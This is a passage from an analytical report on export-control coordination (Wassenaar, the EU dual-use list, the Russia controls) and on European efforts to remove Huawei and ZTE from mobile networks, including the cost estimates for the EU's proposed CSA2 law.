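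Congress had promised a similar reward to countries that cooperated with CoCom, but none had received it by 1991. Eight countries qualified for the new licence exception on its first day. It was a small incentive, since exporters to close partners could already expect approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) estimates that the September additions would save 50 licence applications. Spain, Britain and Canada had also acted before the exception existed. The exception probably did more to keep trade easy among countries that already agreed than to persuade reluctant ones.

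### A common EU list without a Wassenaar decision

EU countries at first had to adopt such controls one by one. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. Article 10 then lets other member states require licences for the same items, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. They are not obliged to, so an item that required a licence in Spain might be exported without one from another EU country.

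In January 2024 the European Commission called for a way to add items to the common EU list when a few members of an export control regime had blocked them. Article 17 lets the Commission change the list only to reflect commitments that the member states have accepted, chiefly as members of such regimes. Wassenaar had made no decision on these items, but its members could still make commitments to one another. On 23 May 2025 all 27 member states told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated that as sufficient and adopted the new list on 8 September. The list took effect on 15 November 2025, after a two-month period in which Parliament and the Council could object.

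According to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells, this was the first EU update to include items that the regimes had not agreed to control. These items, which include quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, have their own "500 series" of numbers. Exporters now face the same list in all 27 countries, although each national authority still decides on its own licences. Russia had no part in the decision, but the decision depended on every member state accepting the commitments, so one reluctant government could presumably have held it up.

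In September 2026 the Commission used the same method again to add controls on equipment for inspecting the masks that carry circuit patterns in extreme ultraviolet lithography, machines that clean single wafers, and some advanced computing chips, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Britain's planned update for December 2026 likewise combines the regimes' 2025 decisions with controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing. The extra controls are now part of the routine yearly revision and no longer depend on Russia's agreement.

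### What allies can control under their own laws

A shared list covers only one of the four main kinds of American control. CSIS found that most allies had no equivalent to any of the other three: the Entity List, the foreign direct product rule and controls on services. The table is current to March 2025, except that it includes the EU's later change to its list. WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction.

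| | Listed items beyond the regimes | Named users | Forbidden uses | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Common list since November 2025 | None; sanctions only | WMD and military, possibly wider | WMD only |
| Netherlands | Yes; chipmaking equipment in 2023 | None; sanctions only | As for the EU | WMD only |
| Germany | Yes, under Article 9 | None; sanctions only | As for the EU | WMD only |
| Japan | Yes; 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023 | WMD and some military users | WMD and military | WMD only |
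| South Korea | Yes | Yes, but narrower than the US list | WMD and military | WMD only; a separate law protects industrial technology |
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes, but narrower than the US list | WMD and military | WMD only; other rules limit help to China's chip industry |

The services column does not show that countries interpreted similar laws differently. American law, too, had traditionally restricted services only when they supported weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 BIS told Americans that helping to make advanced chips in China could count as such support and therefore required a licence. The allies did not interpret their own laws that way, so a Dutch or Japanese engineer could in principle service a machine in a Chinese chip plant where an American could not. South Korea and Taiwan closed part of this gap with laws outside their export control systems. South Korea has used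 its industrial technology law to stop companies from transferring know-how to China even where no weapons were involved.

CSIS found that no ally had publicly restricted exports to named Chinese AI or chip companies the way the United States had. Taiwan did so three months later, when it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to its own list of restricted companies.

The allies also lack a rule that controls goods made abroad with their technology. In July 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for shipments to South Korea of several chemicals used in making chips. Japanese companies then legally moved production of those chemicals to subsidiaries in South Korea, which defeated much of the purpose of the controls. An equivalent of the foreign direct product rule would have let Japan control the subsidiaries' output.

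Legal powers do not fully explain why allies restrict less than the United States. Japan announced its 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment under a 1949 law, and the Netherlands used Article 9, so both could have acted sooner if they had wanted to. Allen and Goldston conclude that willingness and the capacity to enforce also matter. The same control list also produces different results if one government refuses nearly every application and another approves many.

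### Why keep the broad forum

Like-minded states may still have reasons to stay in Wassenaar with Russia, even if they can agree on new controls without it. György Molnár, who heads Wassenaar's secretariat and so has an interest in its survival, defended the forum at an arms trade conference in August 2026. His *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026) called the control lists "a public good" that any country can use, whether or not it is a member. The secretariat also holds regular discussions with 45 countries outside the Arrangement and publishes 25 sets of guidelines and best practices.

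States outside the Wassenaar Arrangement can still control the items on its list, as Taiwan does. A government that wants to stay out of the rivalry between Washington and Beijing can more easily adopt a list that Russia, India and South Africa have also approved than one from a small group of American allies. Shared lists also help exporters, because the United States and the EU number many items the same way. The controls agreed outside Wassenaar are less uniform. In September 2024, a company had to check each item and each country to learn whether it needed an American licence.

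The Wassenaar Arrangement also maintains the much longer list on which the newer controls build. If its members left, they would have to replace its yearly technical review and reports of refused sales, and they would lose a channel to countries that might otherwise become diversion routes. Although Russia is in principle entitled to the reports too, membership has few disadvantages for the like-minded states now that a Russian objection cannot prevent them from acting. American law also requires the government to keep seeking multilateral agreement on the items it listed in 2024, so Wassenaar could still adopt them if Russia dropped its objections.

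## Huawei in mobile networks, from national bans to European law

Governments have no forum like Wassenaar for decisions about what to buy. Those that wanted Chinese equipment out of their mobile networks acted under their own laws, at different times and to different degrees. Australia acted in 2018 and Britain in 2020. The European Union agreed on voluntary measures in 2020, and since January 2026 it has been debating a law that would make removal compulsory. The main target has been Huawei, along with ZTE, a smaller, state-owned Chinese vendor. Strand Consult, a consultancy that has long argued for removing high-risk suppliers, estimates that they still accounted for about 30 per cent of the EU's mobile network equipment at the start of 2026, down from about 45 per cent a few years earlier.

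### What critics fear and what Huawei replies

A mobile network has a core of central systems that identify subscribers and route their traffic, and a radio access network of antennas and base stations that connect their phones. The operator depends on the vendor long after the sale, because the vendor usually maintains the equipment and updates its software. A government with power over the vendor could use that access to spy on traffic or to shut down part of the network in a crisis. Rühlig (2025), in *The “Huawei Saga” in Europe revisited*, calls sabotage a more severe danger than spying. China might not need secret access, since a threat to withhold maintenance could be enough to influence a government.

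Huawei says that its employees own almost all of the company and that it is not a state enterprise. Rühlig argues that these owners may not control it. A trade union runs the employee share scheme, and Chinese law places unions under the leadership of the Communist Party, although it is unclear whether that leadership extends to the scheme. Employees elect representatives to run the company, but they can choose only from a list of candidates, and outsiders cannot see how that list is drawn up. Article 7 of China's Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to cooperate in intelligence work, and China has no independent courts that could protect a company that refused. Huawei has also received as much as $75 billion in state support over 25 years, by the Wall Street Journal's count.

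Nobody has publicly proved that Huawei built a back door into its equipment. Independent evaluations found poor software engineering that the company was slow to fix, and German media reported that tests by the federal information security agency revealed no hidden access. Huawei's defenders add that it would lose good profits in Europe if anyone caught it helping Chinese spies. Critics worry about what Huawei could do in the future, even if it has done nothing wrong so far. A vendor can change harmless equipment with a software update, and no inspection can show what Beijing would order during a war. The dispute is therefore about how much a country should spend to avoid a risk it cannot measure.

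Many operators hoped to limit the cost by keeping Huawei out of the core and leaving it in the radio network, where most of the equipment is. Vodafone told investors in February 2020 that it would replace Huawei in its European cores for about €200 million, and called the radio network "non-sensitive". Critics doubt that 5G allows such a clean division, because it runs more functions as software and moves some sensitive ones from the core towards the edge of the network. Readings of Germany's official list of critical functions also conflict, with Rühlig writing that it leaves out 5G base stations and Strand Consult that it includes them.

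### Australia's decision and the Prague criteria

Australia rejected the division between core and radio network in August 2018. Its government told operators that they might fail in their legal duty to protect a 5G network if they used vendors likely to be subject to foreign government orders that conflicted with Australian law. The guidance named no company, but Huawei announced the same day that Australia had barred it and ZTE. Mike Burgess, who then headed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, explained later that year that a threat anywhere in a 5G network would threaten all of it.

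Australia could act early because its operators had not yet built their 5G networks and the law already required them to protect their networks. European operators had more to lose. Within weeks of Australia's decision, Huawei's representatives in Berlin asked the German government to promise not to consider a ban. A ministry official later told Rühlig that the government had seen no reason to consider one because operators had described Huawei as reliable.

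The United States pressed its allies to follow Australia. In March 2019 its ambassador in Berlin, Richard Grenell, threatened to reduce intelligence sharing if Germany admitted Huawei. Rühlig judges that the threat was empty. The Czech government tried a less confrontational approach. In May 2019 it hosted officials from some thirty countries, the EU and NATO at a conference in Prague, but did not invite China or Russia. The Czech chair then published the Prague Proposals, non-binding recommendations for choosing 5G suppliers. The participating governments did not sign them.

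The Proposals named no vendor or country. They advised governments to consider the risk that a third country could influence a supplier, including that country's system of government and whether it had agreements with other countries on security, cybercrime or data protection. They also called for transparent ownership and financing. A government could use these criteria to find Huawei unacceptable without saying that it had joined an American campaign. It could also decide that the risk was manageable, since the Proposals set no threshold and did not require anyone to publish the result.

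### How American chip rules changed Britain's decision

Britain had long tried to manage the risk from Huawei by inspecting its products. BT, the former telephone monopoly, had bought the company's equipment since 2005. From 2010, a centre funded by Huawei and overseen by British officials examined the hardware and software. The inspectors repeatedly reported weak engineering, but the government believed it understood the equipment well enough to contain the risk.

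In January 2020 Britain decided to allow Huawei a limited role in its mobile networks. It told operators to exclude high-risk vendors from the core and from networks near sites such as military bases, and to limit them to 35 per cent of the rest. BT estimated that compliance would cost £500 million over five years.

The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, but the company could still design its own chips and have them made by TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. In May 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied a new version of the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made from Huawei's designs with American equipment or software. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. In August BIS extended the rule to standard chips that Huawei might buy from other designers, if those chips were made with the specified American technology.

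Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the consequences of the American rules and withdrew its earlier confidence in Britain's plan, which relied on knowledge of Huawei's existing equipment. Huawei would have to redesign its products around chips from other sources, with different design tools and untested factories. British inspectors could not vouch for the new products, because their knowledge of the old ones would be much less useful. Huawei might also struggle to supply parts at all.

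On 14 July 2020 the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove all of it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Parliament passed a law in 2021 that let ministers enforce the decision. Ministers left older 2G, 3G and 4G equipment in place, arguing that the American rules affected only future supply. That argument would also have let operators keep the 5G equipment they had already installed, so the removal order went further than the technical argument required. Politics probably explains much of the difference. More than thirty Conservative members of parliament had rebelled over Huawei in March, and relations with China were worsening over Hong Kong.

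American restrictions on sales to Huawei thus helped persuade Britain, an ally, to stop buying from the company. The rules did not require Britain to act, but they made the risk harder to manage for every country that relied on inspecting Huawei's equipment. Other governments faced the same facts, but not all of them reached Britain's conclusion.

### Who was in the Clean Network

In August 2020 the US State Department expanded its 5G campaign into the Clean Network, which asked governments and companies to keep Chinese suppliers out of mobile networks, app stores, cloud services and undersea cables. By the end of Donald Trump's first term, the department claimed more than 50 nations and 180 telecoms operators as members. If all of them had excluded Huawei, the Clean Network would have been by far the largest coalition of its kind.

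Countries could join the programme without passing a law against high-risk suppliers. The department counted 26 of the EU's 27 member states as members, but by June 2023 only ten EU countries had used legal powers to restrict or exclude such suppliers, according to the European Commission. At the start of 2026 high-risk suppliers still provided more than half of the mobile equipment in Austria, Bulgaria, Germany and Hungary, by Strand Consult's figures. At least three of those four countries were among the 26 the department had counted. Brazil endorsed the programme's principles in November 2020, and a year later it auctioned 5G frequencies without banning Huawei from commercial networks.

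The count of operators has the same weakness. In 2020 the State Department publicised a statement by the head of the Spanish operator Telefónica that its German network would soon be clean. Strand Consult estimated in 2026 that replacing Huawei's 5G radio equipment in Germany would cost Telefónica €0.7 billion.

The claim therefore shows how many governments and companies were willing to express support, but little about what they enacted. Some members, including Britain, Sweden and Denmark, did exclude vendors, but they used national laws and could have done so without the programme. The Biden administration dropped the programme's name but kept pressing allies over Huawei.

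### A voluntary European toolbox

The EU began its own coordination before the Clean Network existed. Its member states are responsible for network security, so in January 2020 their representatives, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency jointly published a "5G toolbox" of recommended measures. The toolbox advised states to assess each vendor's risk profile, to exclude high-risk suppliers from critical and sensitive parts of their networks, including parts outside the core, and to make operators use several vendors. It also acknowledged that technical safeguards alone could not deal with political influence over a supplier.

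Sweden explicitly banned Chinese equipment from critical 5G functions. France required operators to obtain licences of only three to eight years for their 5G equipment, so anyone who bought from Huawei risked having to replace it early. Italy gave its head of government a veto and added paperwork that made non-European suppliers less attractive. Hungary stayed open to Huawei because it valued the technology and its economic ties with China. A Spanish regulator told Rühlig that Spain was cautious about a ban because "we need China for our development".

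By early 2026 other vendors had almost entirely displaced high-risk suppliers from mobile cores, supplying more than 95 per cent of the EU's networks. The high-risk share of radio equipment varied by country, and Strand Consult puts it at 70 per cent in Austria, 67 per cent in Bulgaria, 65 per cent in Hungary, 58 per cent in Germany, 49 per cent in Greece, 43 per cent in Italy and 24 per cent in Spain. Of roughly 100 5G networks in the EU, 60 used only Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung, while about 30 had between 35 and 100 per cent of their radio equipment from high-risk suppliers.

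These figures do not closely follow the strictness of national law. Italy had strong legal powers but a high share, while cautious Spain had a lower share. Operators made many of the choices themselves, especially when they replaced 4G equipment with 5G. In Denmark, two of the three national networks had relied entirely on Chinese vendors, and both changed supplier during that upgrade, when they had to buy new equipment anyway.

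The EU's 5G toolbox helped to remove Huawei from core networks, where operators had few objections and the costs were modest. It left decisions about radio networks, where removal was expensive, to each government. If a government delayed, its operators could install more Huawei equipment and then cite the cost of removing it as a reason for further delay.

### Germany's long compromise

Germany has the EU's largest telecoms market and accounts for about a third of the EU's trade with China. In 2019 a telecoms official from northern Europe told Rühlig that the rest of the continent would follow Germany's decision, but Germany took so long that most of its neighbours decided without waiting for it.

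The German government was divided over whether to ban Huawei. The foreign ministry and the intelligence services distrusted the company, while the chancellery, the ministry responsible for digital infrastructure and the leadership of the information security agency opposed a ban. In December 2019 China's ambassador warned of "consequences" if Germany excluded Huawei, and German carmakers depended heavily on the Chinese market. Mobile operators threatened to demand compensation. Vodafone's German chief said that exclusion could delay 5G by up to five years. Deutsche Telekom spoke of an "Armageddon", although its American subsidiary had built its 5G network without Huawei equipment.

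Deutsche Telekom took the American controls more seriously in private than in public. It made a confidential contract with Huawei to store spare parts containing American technology in Europe, in case new rules cut off supply. The German state owned about 30 per cent of Deutsche Telekom at the time.

A 2021 German law allowed the government to exclude a vendor, but only if the chancellery and the interior, foreign and economics ministries all agreed. It also required vendors to declare that their critical products were trustworthy. The law left the decision on Huawei for later. In 2023 the interior ministry concluded that dependence on Huawei required urgent action, but warned that an immediate and complete ban would considerably restrict network operation.

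In July 2024 the German government finally signed contracts with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica. The operators agreed to remove critical Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026 and to replace critical functions in the software that manages the radio network by the end of 2029. The government presented this as a decisive step. Rühlig calls the 2026 commitment purely symbolic, because the public cores already contained almost no Chinese equipment. The 2029 commitment requires no new antennas or other hardware and, on the dominant reading of the contracts, leaves Huawei's software running in the basebands, which process radio signals and give strong control over the network.

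Rühlig expected the Chinese share of Germany's radio network to stay near 60 per cent until at least 2028, and it was still 58 per cent in early 2026. He also warned that the contracts could make a later ban more expensive, since operators can now cite them in court. In November 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that Germany would not allow Huawei components in its 6G networks. This costs operators little today, because they expect to begin building those networks only around 2030.

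### The proposal to make removal compulsory

After six years of uneven results, the European Commission proposed a binding law on 20 January 2026. The proposal, usually called CSA2, would replace the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. The Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) argues that different national approaches fragment the EU's internal market and leave some countries more vulnerable, and that the effects can spread to the others.

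Under the draft, the Commission could first designate a foreign country as a cybersecurity concern. It could then list suppliers established in or controlled from that country as high-risk. According to the law firm CMS, a listed supplier could not obtain an EU cybersecurity certificate, and the Commission could ban the use of its components. A supplier could seek an exemption if it showed that its home country could not exert undue influence over it.

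Mobile operators would have at most 36 months from the publication of the supplier list to remove listed components from key parts of their networks. Fixed and satellite networks would also face strict rules. Beyond telecoms, the draft covers 18 critical sectors, which Hogan Lovells says range from energy, transport and banking to food, space and research. These sectors would not all face the same removal deadline. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) explains that the Commission or a group of at least three member states could request an EU-wide risk assessment, after which the Commission could propose restrictions on the equipment concerned.

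The British firm Assembly Research argued in a study for Connect Europe, the operators' trade association, that the proposal exceeds the EU's powers because the EU treaty leaves national security to each member state. *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), an account of the study in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, endorses that argument. The Commission bases its proposal on its power to regulate the internal market and says that the law would not prevent states from taking further national security measures. That would allow stricter national rules, but a government that considers Huawei safe would still have to remove it.

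The other objection concerns trade law. In June 2026 China asked the EU at the World Trade Organization's services council to delete or substantially change the draft's provisions on countries of concern and high-risk suppliers. Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) reports that China argued the draft uses vague "non-technical risks" to exclude companies because of their nationality. In July the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade said the draft went further than security required and conflicted with European commitments on services and investment, according to Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026).

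The EU would probably rely on the WTO's security exceptions, which permit some trade restrictions that are otherwise forbidden. A WTO panel ruled in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that it could review whether a state had met the conditions for using these exceptions, including the existence of an emergency in international relations. A peacetime ban on ordinary telecoms equipment might not meet those conditions. China could bring a case only after the EU adopted the law, and such cases take years.

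### What removal costs

The cost of a ban depends heavily on what operators have to replace and when. The United States paid small, mostly rural operators to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, and Congress provided $1.9 billion for the programme in 2020. The operators' approved costs came to about $4.98 billion, so the regulator could at first reimburse only about 40 cents of each dollar. Congress supplied the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024. These figures exclude the large American carriers, which did not use Huawei equipment. The programme shows that early estimates can be far too low, although Strand Consult reasonably objects that the cost of replacing scattered rural networks is a poor guide to the cost of replacing a national one.

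The British government expected its two decisions of 2020 to cost up to £2 billion in total and to delay 5G by two to three years. BT estimated its own cost at £500 million in January, before the removal order, and said in July that it could meet the new requirements within that sum. Strand Consult notes that BT had already planned much of this spending and was making it earlier. The firm puts the annual cost of £100 million at about 2.4 per cent of BT's capital expenditure on its network.

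The European estimates differ by far more. The Commission expected mobile operators to pay €3.4 to €4.3 billion a year for three years, or €10 to €13 billion in total. GSMA Intelligence's *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026) puts the total at €30 to €40 billion. Seven operators paid for that study and supplied the cost data. In September 2026 the heads of 17 operators cited the upper figure in a public letter against the proposal, as Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026) reports. The signatories included the chief executives of Orange, Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica, according to Global Times' *China urges EU to avoid discriminatory restrictions* (2026).

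Much of the gap arises because the Commission's estimate covers only mobile networks. The operators' estimate, from GSMA Intelligence, also includes about €5 billion for fixed networks and €9 to €12 billion for the transport networks that carry traffic over long distances. Its figure for mobile networks alone is €16 to €22 billion, about one and a half times the Commission's.

GSMA Intelligence had data from operators with nearly half of the EU's mobile connections and extrapolated to the rest. For its upper estimate, it assumed that the remaining operators face the same average cost per connection. For its lower estimate, it assigned that cost only to operators that seem to have launched a network with high-risk equipment in the past ten years. The surveyed operators were more likely to have done so, at 71 per cent against 51 per cent, which makes the upper estimate look too high. But both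 estimates leave out the remaining value of discarded equipment and the cost of disruption.

Strand Consult puts the cost for Germany much lower, at €2.5 billion. It assumes that new 5G radio equipment costs €50,000 at each of about 46,000 sites, although that comes to €2.3 billion. Rühlig counts more than 100 million German mobile subscriptions, so Strand Consult's total is less than €25 per subscription. GSMA Intelligence estimates €30 to €42 per connection across the EU, including countries with little Chinese equipment. Its estimate also covers network cores and management systems, but the two sides evidently disagree about prices as well as scope.

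Strand Consult calls such costs manageable because they arise only once, but its own figures suggest that the deadline would still be hard on operators. It estimates that replacement would cost Deutsche Telekom €1.1 billion in Germany, where the company normally invests about €300 million a year in its radio network. That is more than three and a half years of investment, and the draft allows three years. A paper published by BEREC (2026), the body of European telecoms regulators, similarly warns against forcing operators to replace equipment quickly before they have paid it off. Connect Europe wants public money to cover the cost.

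#### Would the remaining vendors charge more?

Huawei and ZTE hold about 32 per cent of the European telecoms equipment market, according to figures in Science and Technology Daily. Losing that share of supply would have a cost of 21 per cent under the substitution formula in the first section, if σ is 3 and the remaining suppliers keep their prices unchanged. Ericsson and Nokia would have less reason to keep their prices unchanged without Chinese competition.

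GSMA Intelligence estimated how much the remaining suppliers might raise prices, using a method that competition authorities apply to mergers. The method assumes that the excluded vendors' sales pass to the remaining suppliers, which then have less to lose from charging more. It predicts price increases of 24 per cent for mobile equipment, 19 per cent for fixed and 10 per cent for transport. Operators would pay about €8.5 billion more from 2027 to 2030, on top of the replacement cost. The method is static, so it does not account for new suppliers or for Samsung expanding in Europe.

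Experience so far is less alarming, though it comes from countries that gave operators more time. Strand Consult cites a study by the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank, which found no evidence in 39 countries that replacing high-risk suppliers slowed 5G or weakened networks. Denmark had the fastest average downloads among 29 European countries in a June 2026 survey. Denmark's result is good evidence that a country can have an excellent network without Huawei, but weaker evidence about price, because Huawei was still competing for contracts elsewhere in Europe while Denmark changed suppliers.

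The largest estimate comes from KPMG, working for the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU. It puts losses at €367.8 billion from 2026 to 2030 across all 18 sectors, with about €57 billion of that in telecoms, according to The Next Web's *Chinese chamber of commerce puts a $432bn price tag*. This estimate is the least useful for judging the telecoms rules because the total includes other sectors and wider economic effects, and assumes a forced replacement of Chinese suppliers in sectors where the draft sets no deadline for replacing them.

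### Governments soften the draft

Member governments have proposed two significant changes. The first would loosen the 36-month deadline. According to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, the governments want the time limit to reflect the level of security risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives. An operator with recently installed Huawei equipment could then argue for several more years. Flexibility would reduce waste, since radio equipment wears out and becomes obsolete anyway, but it would also reward operators that kept buying from Huawei after the 2020 toolbox.

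In late November 2026, governments reportedly agreed to drop the power to list risky countries. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) summarises Politico's reporting that they feared Chinese trade retaliation. The EU could still restrict individual companies, and it would consider risks from foreign countries when assessing each sector. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the change. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

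Under the original draft, a decision about China could have exposed any Chinese-controlled supplier in the 18 sectors to exclusion. Regulators would now have to make a case against each company, and Beijing could threaten retaliation each time. Huawei could still be excluded, since regulators have studied it for years and could list it by name. The change matters more for companies they have not yet examined.

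None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) confirms that Parliament and the member governments have equal say, so they must still agree on a text. In early December 2026 the 2020 toolbox therefore remained voluntary, and operators' duties depended on national rules. Some countries are still tightening those rules. Strand Consult expected Poland to adopt restrictions during 2026, which could cut the EU-wide share of high-risk suppliers by about five percentage points. It forecast a share of 20 to 25 per cent when a new EU law took effect, perhaps in 2028.

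### What the American controls did to Huawei

The export controls hurt Huawei's phone business far more than its networks. New Huawei phones lost Google's apps after the 2019 Entity List decision and advanced chips after the 2020 rules. The company's share of the European handset market fell from about 20 per cent in the early 2020s to about 2 per cent. The missing apps and chips explain this fall more directly than security concerns, to which Rühlig attributes it. Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020 so that Honor could keep buying parts. Partly because of that sale, group revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021.

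By 2024 Huawei's revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, 3 per cent below its peak. The company had stockpiled chips before the deadlines, and in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. It spent about a fifth of its 2024 revenue on research and development. It also expanded in cloud computing, car technology and, later, AI chips. Throughout this period it remained the world's largest supplier of telecoms network equipment, helped by sales in China, where foreign governments could not ban it.

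Huawei's revenue recovered, but without the controls the company might have grown well beyond its 2020 size, and its phones might still be sold widely in Europe. The controls did not, however, remove Huawei from the networks of countries that chose to keep it. They also gave Huawei and the Chinese state strong reasons to replace American suppliers, including for products that Huawei had been content to buy.

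The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, estimates that the controls also cost American companies $33 billion in sales to Huawei. Huawei bought about $11 billion of American parts and services in 2018, so the estimate equals three years of purchases at that rate. Any such estimate depends on how much Huawei would have bought without the controls. Huawei was already designing more of its own chips before 2019, which would have reduced its American purchases in any case.

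The American chip industry probably lost less revenue overall than it lost in sales to Huawei, because customers who turned to Apple, Xiaomi or Ericsson bought products that also contain American chips. The US government also allowed some trade to continue, approving 113 licences for Huawei's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. These were worth a nominal $61 billion, though companies often ship much less than a licence permits. The lost revenue still matters because chip companies pay for much of their research out of current sales.

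## The export controls on Russia since 2022

The foreign direct product rule had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States applied the same kind of rule to a whole country. *Sweeping Export Controls on Russia and Belarus Reach New Heights*, by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2022), describes three new licence requirements. The first covered exports to Russia of listed items, from electronics to aerospace equipment. The second was the countrywide foreign direct product rule. The third covered almost everything destined for Russian military users, even pencils, but exempted food and medicine (CNAS, 2022). In early March, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Imposition of Sanctions Against Belarus Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) applied the same measures to Belarus.

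The EU, Britain, Japan and others adopted similar controls within days or weeks. Russia could have blocked a joint decision in the Wassenaar Arrangement, so each government acted under its own law. American officials call the group the Global Export Control Coalition. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), published by the Kyiv School of Economics' research institute (KSE), counts twelve participants, or 38 governments if the EU's 27 members are counted separately. Besides the obvious American allies, they include Switzerland, Singapore and Taiwan.

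### An exemption for states with matching rules

The United States exempted a country from all or part of the new foreign direct product rules if its government committed to substantially similar controls. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, so a South Korean chip plant with American machines would have needed an American licence for many of its sales to Russia. BIS added South Korea to the list after its government made the commitment, and South Korean exporters could then deal mainly with their own licensing office.

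In the pipeline dispute of 1982, the United States gave orders directly to companies in Europe, and their governments told them to disobey. In 2022 it offered to exempt companies in any allied country whose government imposed equivalent controls. The United States gave up almost nothing by doing so, since it was only lifting a burden it had just created. It is hard to tell how many governments the offer persuaded. The EU was already preparing its own sanctions when Russia attacked. The exemption probably mattered more in South Korea, whose chip industry was more exposed to American licensing. China, India and Turkey could have earned the same exemption, but they preferred to keep trading with Russia.

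### A common list of battlefield parts

By 2024 the coalition restricted exports to Russia in 2,067 of 4,646 product categories, including perfume and cigars. Customs officers could not check them all with equal care, so the governments drew up a short list of the goods that mattered most on the battlefield. Investigators took apart Russian missiles and drones in Ukraine, and officials matched the parts to six-digit customs codes, which are the same around the world. The list also included goods Russia needed to make the weapons.

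The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Common High Priority List* ranks tariff codes by how important the goods are to Russian weapons and how few other suppliers Russia could turn to. An early version, in guidance from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had nine codes, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted*. In July 2023 BIS published 38 codes agreed with the EU, Japan and Britain, and it later added seven more, including some for bearings and navigation antennae. Machine tools and their parts brought the total to 50 in early 2024.

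A freight forwarder who has never read an export regulation still knows a shipment's customs code, but the codes are broad. The code for processors and controllers covers both cheap washing machine chips and chips that guide missiles, so the trade figures are hard to interpret. The table combines the list's tiers with KSE's findings for each.

| Tier | Goods | What happened to Russia's imports |
|---|---|---|
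| 1 | Integrated circuits | Hong Kong became the main source but did not match earlier Dutch shipments |
| 2 | Wireless, satellite navigation and passive components | Non-Chinese suppliers sold at a discount to world prices |
| 3.A | Discrete electronic components, navigation equipment, cameras | China became the main source; sales from India surged briefly in 2024 |
| 3.B | Bearings, optical and other mechanical parts | Probably little decline; Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand sold more |
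| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Russia paid a significant premium |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools | Imports rose, mostly from China at high prices |

### How far imports fell

Direct sales from the coalition to Russia collapsed. *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) compares the EU's exports of embargoed goods to Russia with its exports of other goods and its exports to other countries, and estimates that the embargo cut exports of high-priority goods by 93 per cent. Sales from South Korea and Taiwan took longer to fall than those from most of Europe, and both still reported meaningful sales in early 2023.

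Estimates of Russia's total imports of controlled goods conflict. Risinger and colleagues find that the value of Russia's imports of listed goods fell by more than half for an extended period, although its arms industry needed more of them. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so they added up the sales its trading partners reported. An earlier KSE study, *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024), found much smaller declines. According to the Ukrainian outlet UBN, it found that imports of military components in the first nine months of 2023 were only 9.1 per cent below their pre-invasion level, and that imports of a broader group of dual-use goods were down 28.5 per cent.

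*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), from the French research institute CEPII, reports less favourable results still. It uses a database that includes Russian customs declarations to compare each product's volumes in 2021 and 2023. For 73 per cent of the high-priority products, other countries' extra sales fully made up for what the sanctioning countries had stopped selling.

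The studies conflict partly because they count different things. Emlinger and Lefebvre count product categories, so a minor type of bearing weighs as much as all processors. Russia could replace most categories and still lose much of the total value if the expensive ones were hardest to replace. The source of the data probably matters more. Sellers who fear American penalties have reason to hide their trade with Russia, and KSE's researchers found that partner countries, especially China and Hong Kong, report noticeably less trade than Russian customs records show. KSE Institute warned in the headline of its tracker for the third quarter of 2026 that official data may understate these imports. The fall of more than half is therefore best read as an upper estimate.

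### Chinese substitutes and Western goods by other routes

China's share of Russia's imports of listed goods rose from 25–30 per cent before the war to 75–85 per cent. Much of the increase consisted of Chinese substitutes, and some consisted of Western products diverted to Russia. Trade statistics by country cannot separate the two because many Western companies make their chips in Asia.

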